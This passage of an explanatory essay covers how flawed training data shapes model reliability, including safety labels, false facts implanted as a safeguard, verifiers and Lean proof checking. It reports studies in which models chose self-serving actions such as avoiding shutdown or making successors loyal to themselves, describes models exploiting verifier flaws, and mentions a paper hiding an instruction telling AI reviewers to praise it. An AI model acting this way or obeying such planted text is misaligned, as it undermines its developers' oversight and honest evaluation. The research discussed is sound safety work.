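Labels can also teach a model to monitor its own output. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tested this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. Models could learn that a drug causes heart failure, since patients need such warnings, but were supposed to refuse when someone asked which drug would cause it. The researchers removed all statements that went from a harmful effect to the drug, but the models could still work out the forbidden answers by reversing the permitted statements. When an attacker supplied the first word of the answer, the models gave the harmful answer 30.6 percent of the time. After harmless fine-tuning, the figure was 43.2 percent.

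Rewriting the dangerous statements as warnings gave worse results, with harmful answer rates of 43.0 and 62.0 percent. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73 to 54 percent. The best compromise was to filter out the dangerous statements and insert a label, "safe" or "unsafe", after each short stretch of the remaining text. The model learned to write these labels itself and to stop after writing "unsafe". Harmful answer rates fell to 7.6 and 2.2 percent, and accuracy on safe questions was 75 percent.

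The labelled model also received matching labels in post-training, so its gains can't all be attributed to pretraining. Li and colleagues report similar gains against attacks in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on real web text, with labels supplied by a small classifier. A small classifier can label violence or dangerous advice, but it couldn't label statements about Wichita's longitude as true or false.

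### Musk's plan to rewrite human knowledge

Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, has proposed a far more ambitious kind of curation. In a post on 20 June 2025, he said xAI would use the next version of its model Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain Grok on the result. He complained of "far too much garbage" in models trained on uncorrected data (quoted in Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*). Musk had also accused other AI models of ideological bias (Business Today, 2025).

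If one model rewrote a whole corpus, its mistakes would be far more consistent than those of millions of writers. Suppose a corpus has 100 documents on each of 10,000 facts, and each document independently has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. About 100,000 of the million documents are wrong, but most documents are right about practically every fact. Now suppose one model rewrites everything, gets only 1 percent of the facts wrong and repeats each error in all 100 documents. The number of wrong documents falls to 10,000, but there are now 100 facts on which every document is wrong. A learner that follows the majority would get those 100 facts wrong, whereas it would have got almost none wrong from the original corpus.

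Real corpora also contain shared misconceptions, which a good editor could correct but a majority vote would not. But Grok learned from the same uncorrected text, so it may have learned the same misconceptions. It would be a better editor if it checked claims with a verifier or against original records instead of relying on its memory. Keeping the original documents would also help, because rewriting may remove the disagreements that could reveal an editor's mistake.

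The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok* reports that Musk asked users of the social network X to submit "divisive facts" for the retraining, which he described as "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Even if every submission were true, a collection chosen for being divisive could distort a model's picture of a subject. Particle.news' *Elon Musk Plans AI-Driven Rewrite of Human Knowledge* reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus compared the plan to George Orwell's *1984*, in which officials rewrite old newspapers to match the government's current story.

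xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia written by Grok, that October. Neither release shows that the company rewrote an entire training corpus or retrained a model on one.

### Adding true statements

Leaving a falsehood out of later training doesn't necessarily make a model forget it. Tian and Rizoiu trained models that had learned false capital cities on further text that didn't mention those countries. In one experiment, the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the matching true statements suppressed the false answers. However, such training can correct a model's answer to a direct question without correcting decisions that depend on the same fact.

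### Stories about well-behaved AI

Unlike text about geography, text about how AI systems behave can affect what it describes, because it can change the behaviour of a model trained on it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues measured this effect by pretraining four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from an ordinary corpus, and a second from that corpus with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from the ordinary corpus plus machine-written news articles, research papers, science fiction and other documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

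The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one situation, the model had to design its own successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The bad option always offered some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the bad option, in percent. The researchers had written documents about situations similar to those in the first column, but not about those in the second.

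| Training corpus | Situations covered by added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Stories of good AI added | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and doing both was about as effective as adding the examples alone. This is probably because the good stories often showed an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it. The filtered model's training data contained almost no such decisions.

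The drop from 45 to 9 percent alone would be weak evidence, because the researchers had written about 2,800 documents showing the good choice for each situation in that group. The drop from 40 to 6 percent is more convincing, since the model can't have memorized those answers. But both groups use the same simple format, and choosing the better of two described actions is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

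The advantage persisted after post-training. All four models received the same conversational and safety training, and the researchers then instructed them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The ordinary model still chose the bad action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on good examples. Even the model trained on stories of bad AI now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that it had learned to represent bad behaviour more clearly, which made the behaviour easier to correct, as in the experiment with 4chan posts.

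Adding the good examples modestly lowered the average score on seven tests of ability, from 49 percent to between 45 and 47 percent, depending on when the researchers added the examples. Each condition had only one pretraining run, so some of that difference could be due to chance.

### When to add safety data

Developers may be able to get most of this benefit without pretraining a new model. *Alignment Pretraining* also tested adding the good stories only in the last 1 percent of training. After post-training, that model chose the bad action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent when the stories had appeared throughout. The late version used about a tenth as many story tokens.

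Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, studied harmful requests instead. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using text that a classifier had judged safe. They added harmful pages rewritten to explain the danger, examples of refusals and, for some models, a tag marking harmful text. Some models received these additions from the start, some after 20 percent of training, some after 60 percent, and some never.

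With ordinary text generation, starting after 20 or 60 percent gave the safest base models, and training only on safe text gave the least safe. Once the models had been fine-tuned on school mathematics, which can weaken safety training, starting at about 20 percent worked best. But starting at the very beginning worked best when software used the tag to steer the output, because this gives the model the most practice in linking the tag to harmful text. The software tracks several continuations at once and drops those in which the model is most likely to write the tag next.

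Models that were given safety data earlier also saw more of it, so the effect of timing is hard to isolate. But quantity alone can't explain the results, because more safety data did not always make a model safer. Introducing the data early did not reduce general ability. Average scores ranged from 35.6 to 37.2 percent, and the model that had safety data from the start scored highest.

### False facts as a safeguard

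Some researchers have proposed adding falsehoods on purpose. A developer could, for example, train a model on realistic virology textbooks with errors in the dangerous parts. According to Sutradhar and Roger, researchers have already used synthetic document fine-tuning to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. A confident wrong answer could waste a would-be attacker's time or lead to a mistake that draws attention, whereas a refusal or an "I don't know" prompts the attacker to look elsewhere.

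This might work, since the results on implanted beliefs suggest that models readily learn plausible technical falsehoods. But when O'Brien and colleagues added false biology to a filtered corpus, they saw no clear improvement, perhaps because the documents were not consistent with one another. Even a better version would have to withstand an attacker who fine-tunes the model on correct text or puts that text in the prompt.

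False facts would also mislead people with good reasons to ask, such as vaccine researchers, who might not realize they need to check the answer. The damage could also spread beyond the chosen subject, since Sutradhar and Roger found that fine-tuning on one false claim made models worse at telling real things from invented ones.

### Honesty towards models

Critics also object that developers shouldn't lie to their models. Developers can't keep every lie out of a large corpus, but fine-tuning is one of the main ways they tell a model what they want it to know and do. They may one day need a capable model to believe them, for instance when they offer it something in return for revealing that its goals differ from theirs. A record of deliberate deception would make such an offer less credible.

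A capable model might also recognize the documents as fake and learn to repeat their claims without believing them. That would be worse than an ineffective safeguard, since Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found the most misconduct in models that had learned to assert claims they still represented as false.

One reply is that developers can tell the model what they have done. If a virology lecturer announced on the first day that the course contained some false details to frustrate anyone planning a weapon, most students would probably still trust the lecturer on other subjects. Wang, Griffin and colleagues, who developed the method, recommend caution about using it outside research and say that developers who do so should tell the model.

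Disclosure needn't defeat the safeguard, at least in the models tested so far. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about the method before implanting false claims, and in another test put the article in the prompt. Neither weakened the model's belief in the claims. But this also means disclosure has limits, because a model that knows about the method may still be unable to tell which of its beliefs are false. Critics add that a model told only that its developers sometimes lie to it might start to doubt true information. Promising the model that the false claims are limited to virology would do less harm, if developers kept the promise.

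Disclosure is harder to reconcile with safety tests that depend on deception. Researchers may want a model to believe it isn't being tested, to see how it behaves when it thinks its actions have real consequences. They could deceive only research copies and promise to be honest with the models the public uses. But a deployed model may not be able to tell whether it is a research copy, so it could have reason to doubt the promise.

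## What a model trained on imperfect data can be trusted to do

Here, trusting a model with a task means relying on it with good reason. Someone can have good reason to rely on a model for a proof but not for a medieval monk's birth date, because a mistake in the proof is much easier to catch.

### Three kinds of task

Computers can check some work immediately, without relying on the corpus. A proof checker can test a proof, and a programmer can run a program. Other work is slow or expensive to check. Doctors have to try a treatment on patients, and a forecaster has to wait for the event. For much of history and current affairs, the only check is other people's testimony, which is often already in the corpus or copied from it.

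False training data should do the least damage where a claim can be checked quickly and the most where only testimony is available, whatever the subject. Anyone in Wichita can check the city's longitude with a sundial and a clock, but the number of people charged with arson in New South Wales is known only from what police and reporters wrote down.

Many tasks require both skill and factual knowledge. In one test of the false cake claim, the model had to write software for a smart oven. Such a program could run without errors and pass every test of its code, but still burn every cake because it relied on the false claim.

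The best test of the claim would be to train matched models on corpora with different amounts of error and compare the damage across the three kinds of task. The existing evidence is less direct and is strongest for mathematics.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes it as a response to a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify every result they use. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, too many for anyone to read. The non-profit that develops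 Lean ran the code through the checker and expressed "full confidence" in it.

Claude's training data very likely included some of the many failed proofs of the same conjecture that people have posted online. They did no lasting harm because, with a checker, false beliefs mostly just waste attempts. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in 10 percent of its attempts. Thirty attempts give it about a 96 percent chance of at least one success. If false beliefs halve its success rate to 5 percent, it needs about 60 attempts for nearly the same chance. The developer pays for more computing, but the checker rejects the bad proofs either way. A false belief does permanent damage only if it keeps the model from ever trying an approach that works.

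On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45 percent came with Lean code, which allows a comparison between checked and unchecked work. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the error broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

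None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, but this is weak evidence that the checked ones are more reliable. All three failed because of the same mistake, so they count as one event, and a randomly chosen manuscript had a 55 percent chance of lacking code anyway. The way the checker works is a better reason to trust the checked proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but worries about serious errors in the unchecked ones (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)). He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve.

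### What a proof checker can miss

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the proof checker Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would not accept a proof of that version, but it would accept a proof of a true statement that was weaker than the one intended. A model that had learned a wrong definition from its corpus could therefore prove a theorem about the wrong thing and pass the check.

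Lean code sometimes doesn't match the paper it accompanies. Of 290 OpenAI results, Xena counts about 38 whose Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did. In September OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that its Lean proof differs from the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

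The checker can also have bugs. In July 2026 someone published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, that passed Lean's checker only because of a bug. In an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers say they issued a fix within an hour of the bug report. In September the security company Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) that a bug in Lean would let a tiny fake proof of the theorem through.

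Rare bugs in a proof checker matter more on hard problems, where fewer attempts are valid. If one attempt in 100 is valid and the checker wrongly accepts one invalid attempt in 1,000, about 9 percent of the accepted proofs will be invalid. If only one attempt in 1,000 is valid, about half will be invalid. Lean's real error rate on ordinary mistakes is presumably far lower, but the calculation shows why people check a major result in several ways.

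Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis used a one-line statement of the conjecture that was already in Lean's standard library, so Alpöge hadn't written it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted it. The checkers are unlikely to share a bug, so their agreement is stronger evidence than the agreement of two language models trained on the same web pages. Some Lean users still expect problems elsewhere. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* offers a bet that, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof of a significant result will survive at least 48 hours of expert attention.

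### Training against a verifier

When a verifier replaces human raters in reinforcement learning, it commonly checks a group of answers to the same problem, giving each correct answer a reward of 1 and each incorrect one 0. The training software then subtracts the group's average from each reward. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers score +0.75 and the others −0.25. Training makes the answers with positive scores more likely. An answer's score does not depend on how often it appears in the corpus.

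AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, began with only the rules of chess, shogi or Go and learned from the results of games against itself. In a match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, it won 155 and lost 6. AlphaZero had no human games to learn from, so it could not pick up players' misconceptions from them, as the small models trained on weak players' games could.

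A language model is in a different position because it starts from its corpus, and reinforcement learning can reward only the answers it produces. Rewards also correct only the errors that affect them. There is no reason to expect practice on a million mathematics problems to correct a false birth date for a medieval monk, for example, if none of the rewards depend on that date.

### When the verifier is wrong

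A verifier can tolerate many random mistakes. If it accepts a wrong answer with probability f₊ and rejects a right one with probability f₋, then a right answer earns on average

(1 − f₋) − f₊ = 1 − f₊ − f₋

more than a wrong one. With f₊ at 10 percent and f₋ at 20 percent, the advantage is still 0.7, so training favours right answers, only more slowly. When the two add up to 1, the advantage disappears, just as Angluin and Laird's customs records become useless when half of them are wrong.

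In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues reported a result that seemed to contradict this. They trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards and with several kinds of faulty ones, then tested it on a standard set of problems. Correct rewards raised its score by about 29 percentage points, random rewards by about 21, and rewards for wrong answers by about 24. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the improvement they produced must have come from something else. The faulty rewards often failed to help models from other families.

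*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains from incorrect rewards to contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the model's training data. When shown the first 60 percent of a test question, the model could often write the rest word for word. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it couldn't have memorized, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation by tracing which layers of the network switch the model from reasoning to recalling a memorized answer.

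*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a different explanation, based on training data it describes as uncontaminated. Training software usually limits how much one update can change an answer's probability. With random rewards, this limit can make the model concentrate on the answers it already favours, which helps if those answers are good. The paper warns that the model can also concentrate on poor answers this way, and that the effect does not replace real rewards. Under both explanations, the faulty rewards brought out something the model had already learned, so *Spurious Rewards* gives developers no reason to be careless about verifiers.

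Consistent mistakes in a verifier are more dangerous, because a model can learn to exploit them. Suppose a model's honest method passes a test 10 percent of the time, while a trick that fools the test always passes. At first the model uses the trick in one attempt out of 1,000. If each round of training makes a method more common in proportion to the reward it earns, the odds of the trick against the honest method grow tenfold per round. They are about even after three rounds and 100 to 1 after five. This calculation ignores any improvement in the honest method, but it shows how a model can come to rely on a trick it rarely used at first.

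In this example the damage comes from a reward that the verifier should have withheld. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) also found that rewards granted by mistake hurt training more than rewards withheld by mistake, in a setting where models that process images and text rewarded agents for following instructions. Developers should therefore prefer a verifier that rejects some good answers to one that accepts some bad ones.

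### Work that is slow or costly to check

In the autumn of 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In the first round, six models did 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with averages of 65 percent (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In results for newer models published in November, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard for an employee on any task.

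The 17-point gap between the two newer models is surprising because they score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks tend to cover tasks that are easy to grade. A high benchmark score is therefore weaker evidence of how well a model does work that is hard to grade.

False beliefs do not seem to have been the main cause of the failures. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. The newsletter article *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from One Useful Thing, likewise finds that the newest models' weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. Anthropic's own report on the same underlying model, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in biology research, such as overestimating how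 new an idea is.

Epoch's tests therefore don't confirm that false data limits this kind of work more than mathematics. They point to another reason for the difference, which is that developers can't quickly check whether a research idea is good. Another model can't easily do the checking, since the models in the November tests preferred their own output to better human work.

False data has a clearer effect in medicine, but quick benchmark checks did not detect the harm in the poisoned models. Forecasts are also slow to check, because someone has to wait for the outcomes. It takes about 80 outcomes to tell whether events that a model calls 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time rather than 60.

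### Claims that rest on testimony

No experiment can check a model's account of a historical event, so an examiner has to take the answers from the same kind of documents that the model learned from. If those documents share an error, the model will repeat it and the examiner will mark it correct, which inflates the model's score.

But a model can depend on testimony and still be reliable. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many documents give it. So false data limits a model most where testimony is the only check and most of that testimony goes back to one source, as with the monk's birth date. A mathematical claim without a checkable proof can be in almost the same position if everyone who repeats it relies on one paper that nobody has read closely.

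### Why clean data would not be enough

A model can produce falsehoods even if every statement in its corpus is true. Kalai and colleagues prove this by connecting the writing of statements with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements, E the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| the number of statements in each. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the corpus and the other half are random errors from E. Anyone can turn a language model into a classifier for this test by accepting a statement whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

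err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ,

where err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_IIV is the classifier's error rate on the test (IIV stands for "Is it valid?"). The last term, δ, is the gap between the probability that the model gives to all the accepted statements together and their actual share of the corpus.

To prove this, suppose the classifier accepts a tenth of all possible errors. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes one of them at least a tenth of the time. Suppose the classifier also rejects a tenth of the statements in the corpus. If δ is zero, the model puts a tenth of its probability on rejected statements. The valid statements among these each have a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|, and errors account for the rest. The accepted and rejected errors therefore have a total probability of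 at least 1/5 − |V|/|E|. The bound has a factor of 2 because the classifier's error rate on the test is the average of its error rates on the two halves, which is only a tenth.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if the accepted statements had too much or too little probability as a group, rescaling their probabilities would lower the prediction penalty. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large and it would predict text very badly.

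The bound is most useful for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthday statements in a corpus are each the only mention of that person's birthday, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The idea, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that when many facts appear exactly once in a sample, many others probably don't appear at all. A model asked about those missing facts can only guess or decline to answer.

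The 20 percent is a rule of thumb for very large samples, because the exact theorem subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for a corpus of N statements, as well as two smaller terms. If δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8 percent with a million statements and about 18 percent with 100 million. The theorem also assumes that the facts are unrelated, so it doesn't cover a wrong value for a fact that a model could infer from others, like the length of Mars's year.

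Some errors don't come from missing facts. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and got the correct answer, 1. Reasoning through the spelling is a more direct remedy for this error than any amount of corpus cleaning.

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right has a higher expected score than an honest admission. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. An answer with probability p of being right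 then scores on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a mistake costs 9 points. At t = 0.75 it costs 3, although the paper prints 2, a small example of how honest mistakes get into a corpus. The arithmetic is easy to check, so a reader who notices doesn't have to take anyone's word for it.

Searching the web reduces such errors but doesn't remove the incentive. When a search finds nothing useful, these tests still reward a guess.

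### Plans that depend on many facts

Small error rates add up in long tasks. If a plan rests on 20 independent facts and the model is right about each with 99 percent probability, the chance that all 20 are right is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Nearly one such plan in five contains at least one false fact. To be 90 percent sure of the whole plan, the user would need each fact to be about 99.5 percent reliable. If someone checks every fact and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, the chance that the whole plan is right rises to 98 percent.

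The facts in a real plan are rarely independent. If all 20 facts came from one source that was either entirely right or entirely wrong, the plan would be fully right 99 percent of the time and every fact in it would be false the other 1 percent. Some errors also matter much more than others. A wrong departure date does more harm to a travel plan than a wrong restaurant address, and OpenAI's single sign error was enough to ruin three manuscripts.

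The same arithmetic explains why a proof of 17 million lines needs a checker. If each line independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that the whole proof was right would be about one in 24 million.

### Evidence that would justify reliance

Where no verifier exists, people need other evidence before they rely on a model. Records of where the training text came from would help. They could show that 20 web pages with the same birth date all copied it from one source, though not whether that source is right. If developers disclosed these records, auditors could also use them to look for claims that a model learned from only one source, where the theory predicts the most errors.

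Tests need to cover decisions as well as answers, since a model can answer a direct question correctly and still act on a false belief. Many tests are also needed. A model with a 1 percent error rate has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 random tests without a mistake, so 300 clean results are fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1 percent. Similar evidence for a rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean results. This works only if the tests resemble the model's actual use and someone knows the right answers, and random tests would still miss a backdoor.

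Live sources can supply facts that are missing from the corpus or have changed since training, but they can also be wrong. An article in the AI Incident Database describes a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT, running the now outdated GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. The papers were real, so a user who checked only that they existed would have found nothing wrong.

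It is worth checking even that a cited paper exists. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports an analysis by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and others, finding that about one in 277 biomedical papers published in early 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Some writers also try to manipulate the models that read their work. One paper had an instruction to AI reviewers to give it a good review, hidden in a figure in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph.

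A search is therefore most useful when it finds a source that doesn't just repeat the claim. For a medical paper, that could be the journal's list of retractions, and for the monk, a scan of the monastery's own records.
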